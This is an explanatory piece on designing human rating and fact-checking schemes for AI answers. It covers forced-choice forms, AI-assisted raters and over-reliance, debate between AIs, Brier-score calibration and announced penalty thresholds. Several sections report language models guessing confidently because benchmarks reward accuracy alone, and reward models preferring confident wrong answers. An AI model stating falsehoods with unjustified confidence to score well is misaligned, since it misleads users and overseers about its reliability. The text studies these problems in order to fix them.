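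Hosking and colleagues let raters answer only yes or no for each error. A rater who runs out of time to check a claim will probably choose "no error", so the claim is counted as correct. This may partly explain why their crowd workers reported factual errors in only 4.3 percent of ordinary texts, while the researchers reported them in 20.3 percent. Hosking's team didn't test whether a "cannot tell" option would have narrowed this gap, but it would have separated unchecked claims from checked ones. Raters may choose this option to avoid work, so the form should require them to note where they looked.

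"Cannot tell" shouldn't also cover cases where the rater has all the facts but the instructions allow two answers. Take the claim in the cold answer that most people are better within seven to ten days. One rater calls it true because most people feel well by then, while another calls it false because a cough can last longer. A single careful rater could see that both judgments are defensible.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the rater lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define the quality being rated. It differs from disagreement between raters because it can exist within one person's judgment.

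Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 60 percent of raters mark the recovery claim true and 40 percent mark it false. Perhaps 60 percent think only "true" is defensible and 40 percent think only "false" is. Or perhaps 20 percent think only "true" is defensible, and the other 80 percent accept both and choose at random. The totals are the same, but in the second case nobody thinks "true" is wrong. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' underlying views only if the form tells them what to do when several answers seem right.

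Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of using human ratings to choose an AI grader, across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. The usual method, which makes raters pick one answer, chose graders that performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with ratings that allowed several answers. This figure comes partly from simulation. The researchers had only each person's single choice, so they tried a range of assumptions about which other answers that person would have accepted.

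A designer can deal with this in two ways. The first is to choose a single reading in advance, for instance by defining "better" as "well enough for normal activities", or by adding a "maybe" or "tie" option with a rule for when to use it. Guerdan's team recommends this wherever possible. It takes little effort and makes scores comparable, but every label then depends on the designer's reading, and raters can agree reliably on something that users wouldn't accept.

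The other option is to let raters mark every score they consider reasonable. This suits ratings that will serve several purposes. For example, a health service might want to block any claim that is false on some reasonable reading, while a researcher comparing models might count the same claim as true. This method takes raters more effort, but a developer who already has a large set of single choices doesn't need to have every item rated again. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

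For the recovery claim, fixing one reading of "better" clearly makes more sense, because the word has an ordinary meaning that the designer can write down. Recording several scores is more suitable for questions such as whether an answer on compulsory voting is fair.

### Evidence, reasons and presentation

A verdict on a claim is more useful if the rater also records the basis for it. In *LFQA-E* (2024), annotators comparing long answers first extracted the key information from a reference answer, then checked whether each answer contained it. Their agreement was about 0.65, where 0 is chance level. The study had no group that skipped the extraction step, so it doesn't show how much that step contributed to agreement.

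*LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of automatic summaries that combine tables and text, showed annotators one claim at a time beside the retrieved evidence. When they rated whether a claim matched a figure with the right explanation, their ratings were identical 74.8 percent of the time and within one point 80.6 percent of the time, so when they differed, it was usually by two points or more. These gaps seem to come more from different understandings of the claim than from different levels of strictness. Unlike a score alone, a short written reason can show which rater misread the claim.

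Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking people to explain their scores will fully reveal their biases. A rater swayed by a confident tone may sincerely cite something else. Giving reasons also takes time, so the form could ask for them only where they're most likely to matter, as Bologna and colleagues did in their pilot studies when a physician disagreed widely with the others.

Since a model's name can sway ratings, the form should show only an anonymous task identifier, as the LOOMSUM form did. An answer may still reveal its model by mentioning its maker or through a recognisable style, so the designer should also remove any self-description. The form should randomise which answer appears first, because order can affect judgments. When *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) swapped the order of two options, the judgments of all three AI models tested shifted to some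 degree. Survey researchers have documented similar effects in people.

The effect of length on ratings is harder to remove. Raters in the Hosking study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Bologna and colleagues told their AI models to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer, yet one model's answers still averaged 170 tokens, compared with 106 for the physicians' answers. They suggest that rating answers sentence by sentence may help counteract the bias towards length. Showing claims in plain, uniform text would also keep headings and bullet points from affecting accuracy scores. But raters who judge usefulness should see the answer as it will appear to users, because length and layout are part of what users receive.

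### The cold answer on two forms

Suppose three raters read the cold answer and score it from 1 to 5. It is friendly enough, well organized and easy to follow, so they give it 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.3. A second answer makes the same first three points and adds that mucus color can't show whether antibiotics are needed, but it sounds hesitant throughout and averages 3.3. A developer who trained a model on these scores would teach it to repeat the myth.

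On the second form, a rater checks each claim against a medical source, with the meaning of "better" fixed in advance.

| Claim | Verdict | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Colds come from viruses | True | Source confirms it |
| Antibiotics have no effect on viruses | True | Source confirms it |
| Most people are better in seven to ten days | True | Most can resume normal activities, though a cough may last longer |
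| Green mucus means you need antibiotics | False | Color alone doesn't show a need for antibiotics |

The form can still give the wrong result if the designer averages the verdicts. Three true claims out of four is 75 percent, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost the same as the first form's 4.3. Padding the answer with six more true claims about rest and fluids would raise its score to 90 percent, but its advice on antibiotics would be just as wrong.

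In one of their analyses, Bologna and colleagues used a stricter rule that fails a whole answer on correctness if it contains a single incorrect sentence. By that rule the cold answer fails and the hesitant one passes, which reverses their order on the first form. However, long answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, a four-claim answer passes 81 percent of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36 percent. A better rule is possible if the form also asks whether a reader would act on the claim. False advice about antibiotics would then fail an answer, while a wrong date in a passing remark about the history of penicillin would only lose it marks.

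## Checking whether an answer is accurate

Raters whose form requires a verdict on every claim still have to work out how to reach one. Jain and colleagues built their AI fact-checker around a five-step method and asked human raters to follow a similar one. They also tested which kinds of help make people better at fact-checking.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The rater starts by splitting the sentence into claims. In one example from the study, the first claim is that strawberries provide vitamin C, and the second is that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. A rater who checks only the first will find plenty of support and may pass the whole sentence.

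Each claim also has to make sense by itself. For example, a rater can't check "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" without going back a sentence to learn that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen. Each claim should also keep its qualifiers, such as "usually" or "in adults". *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-written research reports and found that models drop qualifiers, reverse cause and effect, and merge separate facts into one misleading claim. Splitting a sentence carelessly into claims can hide these errors or add new ones, so Huang's team gave verdicts on whole sentences. A rating form can list the claims under each sentence and still ask for one verdict on the whole sentence.

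The second step is to search for evidence both for and against each claim. The third is to copy the exact words that bear on the claim, with their source. In the strawberry example, one source gave an adult's daily need for vitamin C as 40 milligrams, and another listed 58.8 milligrams in 100 grams of raw strawberries. When Jain's team had people write sample fact-checks to train the AI, software rejected any submission whose quotations didn't match the search results word for word or whose explanations cited no evidence. A rating form could easily include the same checks.

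Checking an answer's claims against the sources it cites is only a starting point. Huang and colleagues point out that this check misses claims that have no citation and passes claims whose source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

Fourth, the rater judges each claim as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. Under Jain's instructions, a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, and an opinion is accurate if it is reasonable and widely held. The "unsupported" option is important because a rater using the rule about contradicting evidence alone would accept an invented claim too obscure for anyone to have refuted. Jain's team counted every verdict other than "accurate" as "inaccurate" when calculating its results. A developer should keep the verdicts separate, because inventing facts and repeating disputed ones are different faults.

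The last step combines the verdicts. In both studies, one failed claim fails the sentence, though that rule is too harsh for long answers.

### How much time to allow

In Jain's later experiments, raters took more than four minutes per sentence, up from under two and a half in the first. The later experiments used only harder sentences and usually gave raters AI material to read. Specialist work needs much more time. Huang and colleagues say one claim in a research report can take hours to verify, and a report may contain hundreds. Wen's evaluators had three minutes per question and accepted most of the polished wrong answers.

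Raters who don't have time to check every claim have to choose which ones to check. Huang's team had experts check 40 claims per report, picking those that were important or likely to be wrong. This is a good way to find serious errors, but it overstates the report's error rate. Raters who also need to estimate that rate should add a random sample of claims.

Jain's raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged it, and the researchers counted it as an error. Counting it that way is reasonable when measuring how often people reach the right verdict, but it would push raters to guess if their ratings were used to reward AI answers.

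### Dividing sentences between an AI and people

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Single raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |

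The paper's appendix puts the majority vote at 84.7 percent, which would narrow the gap with the AI but leave the order unchanged.

People raised overall accuracy only because the researchers sent them the 280 sentences on which people did better than the AI, which was right about 60 percent of the time. On the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92 percent of the time, so asking people to overrule it there would have lowered accuracy.

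But 92 percent accuracy still leaves about 125 wrong verdicts among the 1,638 that no person checked, more than half of all the AI's mistakes. Even perfect raters on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5 percent. Anyone who divides work this way should therefore also have people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts, because otherwise they can't detect a kind of error that the AI makes with confidence.

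A new scheme should also choose its cut-off on one batch of sentences and test it on another. Jain's team chose theirs, a confidence of 62 percent, after seeing which cut-offs worked best on the same sentences they used for testing, a limitation they acknowledge. A range of cut-offs below 74 percent also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 62 percent.

### What the rater should see

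For each sentence, the AI fact-checker produced searches, quotations, reasoning about each claim, verdicts and a confidence score. Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments to find out which of these helped, each with a separate group of about 72 raters. One group worked unaided. Another saw only the search results, and a third saw them with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw a "debate" made up of two full outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate.

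The table compares three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45 percent is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in that row and the AI's accuracy. When shown the full output, raters were much more accurate if the AI was right and much less accurate if it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Accepting an AI's wrong verdict is called over-reliance.

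Raters who saw only the AI's overall verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when the AI also gave its reasoning or its confidence. A bare "accurate" is easier to question than a verdict with an explanation the rater can agree with. Raters still did worse even though the form warned them in several places that the AI could be wrong, and even when the AI's confidence score was low.

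Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations were safer because the AI's mistakes often seem to come after the search. The AI may find the right page and then draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a rater who sees only the page can still get the answer right. However, they didn't check whether the quotations behind the wrong verdicts were sound. The benefit is also less certain than it looks in the table. Of the nine comparisons with unaided raters, only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.023), and it wouldn't be after a strict correction for making nine comparisons.

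### When raters get better

Jain's team later repeated part of the experiment with raters from the same pool, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. Unaided raters were right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, up from 75.1 percent, and on 74.1 percent of the uncertain ones. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output with the confidence score lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0 percent.

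Practiced raters had probably learned to find on their own what the AI had been finding for them, so only its wrong conclusions still influenced them. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of other changes in the pool of raters, and some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

Experience may also explain some of the gain from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, because the experiment in which raters saw the quotations was open to people who had taken part before. In the later round, dividing the sentences between the AI and people gave 90.3 percent with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with raters who saw quotations. The case for dividing the sentences is therefore stronger than the case for any particular kind of help. A scheme that offers help should keep a small group of raters working without it, to show when the help stops being useful.

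### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about a simpler task. They had 162 members of the public check AI-generated claims about three news articles on conservation science, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 percent of the claims were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third had an AI's explanation.

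| Help | Time per correct verdict | Correct verdicts | Facts accepted as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and confidence was about the same in all three groups. Judging from the averages, however, people who read the explanations accepted roughly 60 percent of the wrong facts, compared with about 26 percent for people with the full article and 19 percent for those with the paragraphs. People who read the explanations also rejected almost none of the correct facts. Because most of the facts were correct, accepting too many barely lowered their overall accuracy. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed might choose the explanation without noticing how many wrong facts people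 accepted.

The researchers had told the AI to justify whatever fact it received, although it explained why some wrong facts were wrong instead. Participants, however, expected a second AI to check the fact and say whether it was correct. An explanation that weighed both sides might have done less harm. Readers shown the paragraphs wrongly rejected about 16 percent of the correct facts, perhaps because the supporting text was elsewhere in the article. For facts that summarized several parts of an article, readers were most accurate with the full text, though not significantly more accurate than with the paragraphs.

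Not every study finds that explanations do harm. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested 208 crowd workers on a fact-checking task, comparing explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and a plain certainty figure, with and without the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to catch explanations that were persuasive but misleading. This result supports putting the source beside any explanation that a rater sees. It doesn't show that explanations are as safe as quotations alone, because the comparison group also saw the AI's certainty.

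### Correcting the AI's suggestions

Many rating schemes fill in the AI's verdict and ask the rater to fix it if it's wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement with 2,784 crowd workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Every table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, which the researchers said an AI had read from the table. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong and why.

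Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, evidently because accepting a suggestion was less work. But they also changed fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy was about the same (68 percent with the extra step, 66 percent without). If a missed error is worse than a needless change, the form shouldn't make rejecting a suggestion harder than accepting it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

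Workers caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, which they could spot by looking at the table. They caught only 31 percent of errors when finding the error required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

Workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, but they also changed more figures that were already correct. Workers whose first three suggestions were wrong were about as trusting afterwards as those whose first three were right. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt overall.

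Half the workers could also earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. Jain and colleagues offered a larger bonus, equal to the hourly rate, to raters who were right at least 80 percent of the time. Accuracy among unaided raters rose only from 67.3 to 68.9 percent, which could be chance. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, which was barely statistically significant. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much, even when offered the bonus.

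### Debate between AIs

Debate is meant to deal with one-sided explanations. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that the systems will expose each other's mistakes and the judge will need less expertise than they have. In Jain's study, raters who used debate were 64.9 percent accurate, slightly but not significantly below unaided raters. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. The researchers suspect that some raters ignored the material.

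Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Each judge gave a first verdict, went through three rounds of argument with either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI advisor, and then decided again. Judges could ask questions in both versions. The advisor argued for the wrong answer half the time.

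Correct verdicts rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with the advisor. The advisor was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it correctly opposed a judge's first verdict, about 75 percent of judges changed to the right answer. When it wrongly opposed a correct first verdict, only 49 percent kept the right answer. Debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs most, and its advantage over the advisor was not statistically significant among skeptics.

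The studies most likely got different results because they compared debate with different things. Rahman's judges started from what they already believed, and the AI systems had reference sources, so the debate gave the judges new information. Jain's unaided raters could search the web, so debate had to be better than a person's own research. It also had to work on sentences chosen because the AI was unsure of them, and an AI that is right 60 percent of the time can't add much by arguing both sides.

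Presentation probably mattered as well. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes per claim and let judges question the debaters. Jain's raters got two long outputs at once, about twice as much text as in any other condition, from a model that wasn't trained to argue both sides. Neither study varied these differences separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), suggests that debate can help judges even if they can't question the debaters. People read short finished debates, with three turns of at most 100 words from each side. The topics were scientific developments that few people know about, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Correct verdicts rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single advisor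 brought no improvement. But the judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review show the same pattern. Debate tended to help when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but when they all had the same information, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. Debate is therefore worth trying when raters can't check a claim themselves, for instance because the source is confidential or too technical. When they can look things up, Jain's results favor giving them quotations, which led to significantly higher accuracy than debate.

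### Where the right answers came from

In Jain's study, three raters with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate. Still, if the AI was right about a sentence and the majority was wrong, the study counted that as the AI's mistake. As AI fact-checkers improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are likely to be errors in the labels.

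Huang and colleagues tested how well specialists could check claims from AI-written reports. The specialists had doctoral-level training and had published research in the field they were checking, and the reports answered their own research questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that full payment depended on passing such tests. They judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly.

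The researchers then had an AI check the same claims and submit evidence wherever it disagreed with the existing label. The expert compared that evidence with the reasons on file and decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable AI systems, accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9 percent.

Four in five of the hidden claims contained an error that the researchers had planted, so the figures mostly measure how well people spot planted errors. An expert who accepted every challenge from a good AI would also have improved, which makes it hard to tell careful auditing from over-reliance. Even so, the procedure is a sensible way to maintain gold labels. Each label has a written reason and a version number, so anyone can challenge it later, and the developer scores models only after settling the challenges. But only a disagreement triggers a review, so a mistake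 that the expert and the AI both make stays in the gold labels.

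## Scoring whether stated confidence is justified

A false claim usually does less harm if it is worded as uncertain. Someone with a cold who reads "I'm not certain, but green mucus may mean you need antibiotics" is more likely to ask a pharmacist than someone who reads "you'll need a course of antibiotics". A rater who only marks both claims false gives them the same score despite this difference. To reward it, a rating scheme has to measure how sure an answer sounds and compare that with how often claims stated that confidently are true.

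### Why one answer isn't enough

A rater can rarely tell from one answer whether a model is calibrated, but can usually tell from fifty claims. If two models always sound 90 percent sure, but one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, a rater should expect about 45 of the first model's fifty claims to be true and about 30 of the second's. Luck would rarely explain a gap that wide. A form for rating a single answer therefore shouldn't include the question "Is this answer well calibrated?"

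Raters who must score whether an answer's confidence is justified, even when they can't tell, will probably judge by its tone. Crowd workers already tend to trust assertive text more than it deserves.

### Separating truth from wording

A better design splits the job between two groups. Checkers decide whether each claim is true. Readers see the wording but not the verdicts, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely the text makes each claim sound. A formula then compares the ratings with the verdicts over many claims. Neither group has to think about calibration, and it does no harm if a confident tone sways the readers, because their job is to report how confident the text sounds.

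Readers' own knowledge can distort these ratings. A reader who knows when the Berlin Wall fell may give "it may have fallen in 1989" a high number. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, avoided the problem by using geography questions so hard that few people knew the answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, put hedging phrases into statements that nobody could verify. People who score real answers can't choose the topics, but they can hide the part a reader might know, as in "it may have fallen in [year]". The rest of the sentence should stay, because several cues in one sentence can act together.

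Raters also need to score claims that contain no hedge, and to count them as confident. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones such as "it's definitely".

A formula that needs each claim to be true or false can't score claims rated "disputed" or "unsupported". The simplest approach is to leave these claims out of the score and report how many there were. Without that count, a model that makes many claims too obscure to check would look better than it is.

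### The Brier score

The usual formula is the Brier score, which was developed to judge weather forecasts. Each claim is scored by the squared difference between the probability its wording conveys and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average over all claims, so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, six of them true, and readers interpret its wording as 90 percent confidence in each claim. Each true claim contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The score is the average of these ten values, 0.33. If the wording had conveyed 60 percent confidence throughout, each true claim would have contributed 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

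Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected Brier score. If a claim has probability p of being true and its wording conveys probability q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The wording affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Payment schemes can use the same property to reward raters for reporting their own confidence honestly.

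The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which means sounding surer about true claims than about false ones. For any set of claims, the score equals a fixed amount, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The fixed amount depends only on the share of claims that are true. If six out of ten claims are true, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| What the wording conveys about ten claims, six of them true | Miscalibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
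|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five (four true), 40% on five (two true) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 90% on the six true claims, 70% on the four false ones | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The last two answers both score 0.20 but need different remedies. One is perfectly calibrated but only slightly surer of its true claims than of its false ones. The other states every true claim more confidently than any false one, but it states the false ones much too confidently, so toning down the claims it is less sure of would fix it. A developer who sees only the score can't tell which problem the model has.

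Part of the Brier score is fixed by the share of claims that are true. When nine claims in ten are true, that part is only 0.09, so a more accurate model will usually get a better score even if its stated confidence is no better justified. Comparisons between models should use the same questions and report each part of the score separately.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured calibration and discrimination separately. For calibration, they grouped answers by how confident they sounded and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For discrimination, they measured the chance that a correct answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini had an average gap of 0.48 and a discrimination of 0.76, so its hedges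 were informative even though its wording was far too confident overall. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 0.66 and a discrimination of 0.47, so how confident its answers sounded gave essentially no indication of which were right. Instructing the models to hedge when unsure improved all four figures, most clearly GPT-5-mini's gap, which fell to 0.34.

### How readers hear hedging words

These calculations treat "probably" as if it conveyed one number, but people differ about what such words mean. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites research that found large mismatches between expert panels and the public. Numbers are more precise, but people who are less comfortable with them often misread them.

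Tao and colleagues had four AI models write answers at five levels of confidence, from highly confident to completely uncertain. Crowd workers then scored 10,000 of the resulting sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, with five workers scoring each sentence. Every batch of 105 sentences included five that trained doctoral students had already scored, and the researchers rejected the batch if at least three of the worker's scores on those five were far from the students' average.

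About 90 percent of workers passed, but many still misread the task. Some gave 100 to a refusal to answer, although the instructions said to give it 0. For each confidence level, the researchers then averaged the scores of workers who had always scored refusals correctly, and discarded any worker's score more than one standard deviation from that average. Only 12,762 of 50,000 scores remained, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three scores that the researchers required.

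This screening removes careless work but also honest disagreement, because a worker who hears "I believe" as near-certainty looks the same as one who isn't reading. The remaining scores therefore understate how much readers differ. It would be safer to reject workers based on clear-cut test items, such as refusals, and keep all other scores from those who pass.

The Brier score penalizes ambiguous wording if it is calculated separately for each reader and then averaged. Suppose half the readers take a hedge to mean 50 percent and half take it to mean 90 percent. If the claim is true, their average reading of 70 percent scores 0.09, but the average of their separate scores is 0.13. The extra 0.04 is the variance of the readings, and it is the same if the claim is false. This penalty seems right, since the wording will have misled some of the audience.

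Yeh and colleagues propose a measure that gives extra weight to claims that readers interpret similarly. Agreement matters because a false claim that every reader hears as certain misleads them all. But in their own comparison, which used language models as readers, the measure scored true claims heard as about 45 percent likely worse than false claims heard as about 66 percent likely, because readers agreed more closely on the true claims. The ordinary Brier score, averaged over readers, scored the false claims worse, which is the more sensible order for rewarding answers.

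#### Differences between languages

Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, always with a phrase showing how sure it was. Three speakers of each language sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Agreement between them was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The speakers mostly agreed about weak phrases and disagreed about where "moderate" ends and "strong" begins.

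GPT-4o also followed each language's habits. In Japanese, 59 percent of its phrases were weak. In Mandarin, 80 percent were strong, compared with 42 percent in English. When it answered with strong certainty, it was wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. These error rates are probably out of date because GPT-4o dates from 2024, but people's reading habits change more slowly.

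Rathi's team showed bilingual people a question and the opening of an AI's reply, and had them choose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The participants were significantly more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation, which canceled out the protection that the many Japanese hedges might have given against trusting wrong answers. A scheme therefore needs readers who are native speakers of the answer's language, and its designers shouldn't translate a table of English hedges into other languages.

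#### Replacing readers with a model

Once people have scored enough sentences, a small model can learn to predict their scores. Tao and colleagues trained one on human readings, and its typical error on sentences it had not seen was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 13.5 points for asking GPT-5 directly. The small model costs almost nothing to run, but the test sentences were those that passed the screening, and only 64 of them came from the high-confidence level. This is limited evidence of how well the model scores strongly worded claims, where overconfidence does the most damage.

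An AI reader can be consistent without being accurate. Cerda-Mardini's team gave nine models simulated predictions and had them pick the best description from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase each time they saw the same input, but they often used a weaker phrase for a higher probability. Giving them the relevant statistics didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, and turning numbers into words isn't quite the same as turning words into numbers, but the result is a good reason to keep checking an AI reader against people.

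### Scoring with an announced threshold

For short factual questions, a simpler method doesn't need readers, because the model either answers or says "I don't know". The scorer chooses a threshold t and states it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).

If a model has a probability p of being right and the threshold is t, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), so guessing is worthwhile only if p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent.

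A model that guesses might answer all ten questions and get six right, while a careful model might answer five, get them all right, and decline the rest.

| Scoring | Guesser | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 6 | 5 |
| Threshold 50% | 2 | 5 |
| Threshold 75% | −6 | 5 |
| Threshold 90% | −30 | 5 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right is the better choice. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has an AI grade answers from 1 to 10, and even there an honest admission may score below a passable answer with invented content. Kalai's team therefore wants announced thresholds in the main benchmarks,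 not just in special tests for hallucination. (The first version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are familiar from school exams. The new element is telling the model what the penalty is. Otherwise it has to guess how cautious to be, and no model can score best under every penalty unless it is always right. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake would do. Kalai's team considers this impractical because harm depends on the question and the user, and accepts somewhat arbitrary confidence thresholds as long as everyone can see them. A developer with a narrow purpose can choose less arbitrary ones, such as a higher threshold for dosage questions than for film trivia.

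#### The test on four models

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scoring changes which methods look worthwhile. They used 4,326 SimpleQA questions and a safeguard in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers conflict.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score with an announced penalty of 1, without and with the safeguard |
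|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers from every model. It raised every model's score under the announced penalty but lowered every score under ordinary accuracy, so a developer following an accuracy leaderboard would drop the safeguard. The announcement also changed the models' behavior. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, presumably because it had been declining questions that it could sometimes get right.

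The experiment doesn't show that current benchmarks cause hallucination or that new ones would fix it, because nobody trained a model under the announced penalties. The claim about cause still depends on the argument from incentives. That argument is sound but incomplete, since leaderboards are only one of the pressures on a model, and training on human ratings can also favor confident answers.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real users rarely state a threshold, so a benchmark without one is closer to everyday use. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess". Raters still need the procedure with checkers and readers for those answers and for long answers with many claims.

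### Reward models that mark down doubt

Even if raters score confidence fairly, the reward model trained on their ratings may not. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left the rest direct.

A capable reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. The Brier score gives the same order if the hedge conveys, say, 60 percent and the direct answer 90. The five reward models didn't follow it. All of them preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy in picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent. (The paper doesn't say whether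 this means percentage points.)

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference shows the direction in which hedging shifts the numbers, and they removed the component along that direction from every answer's list before scoring.

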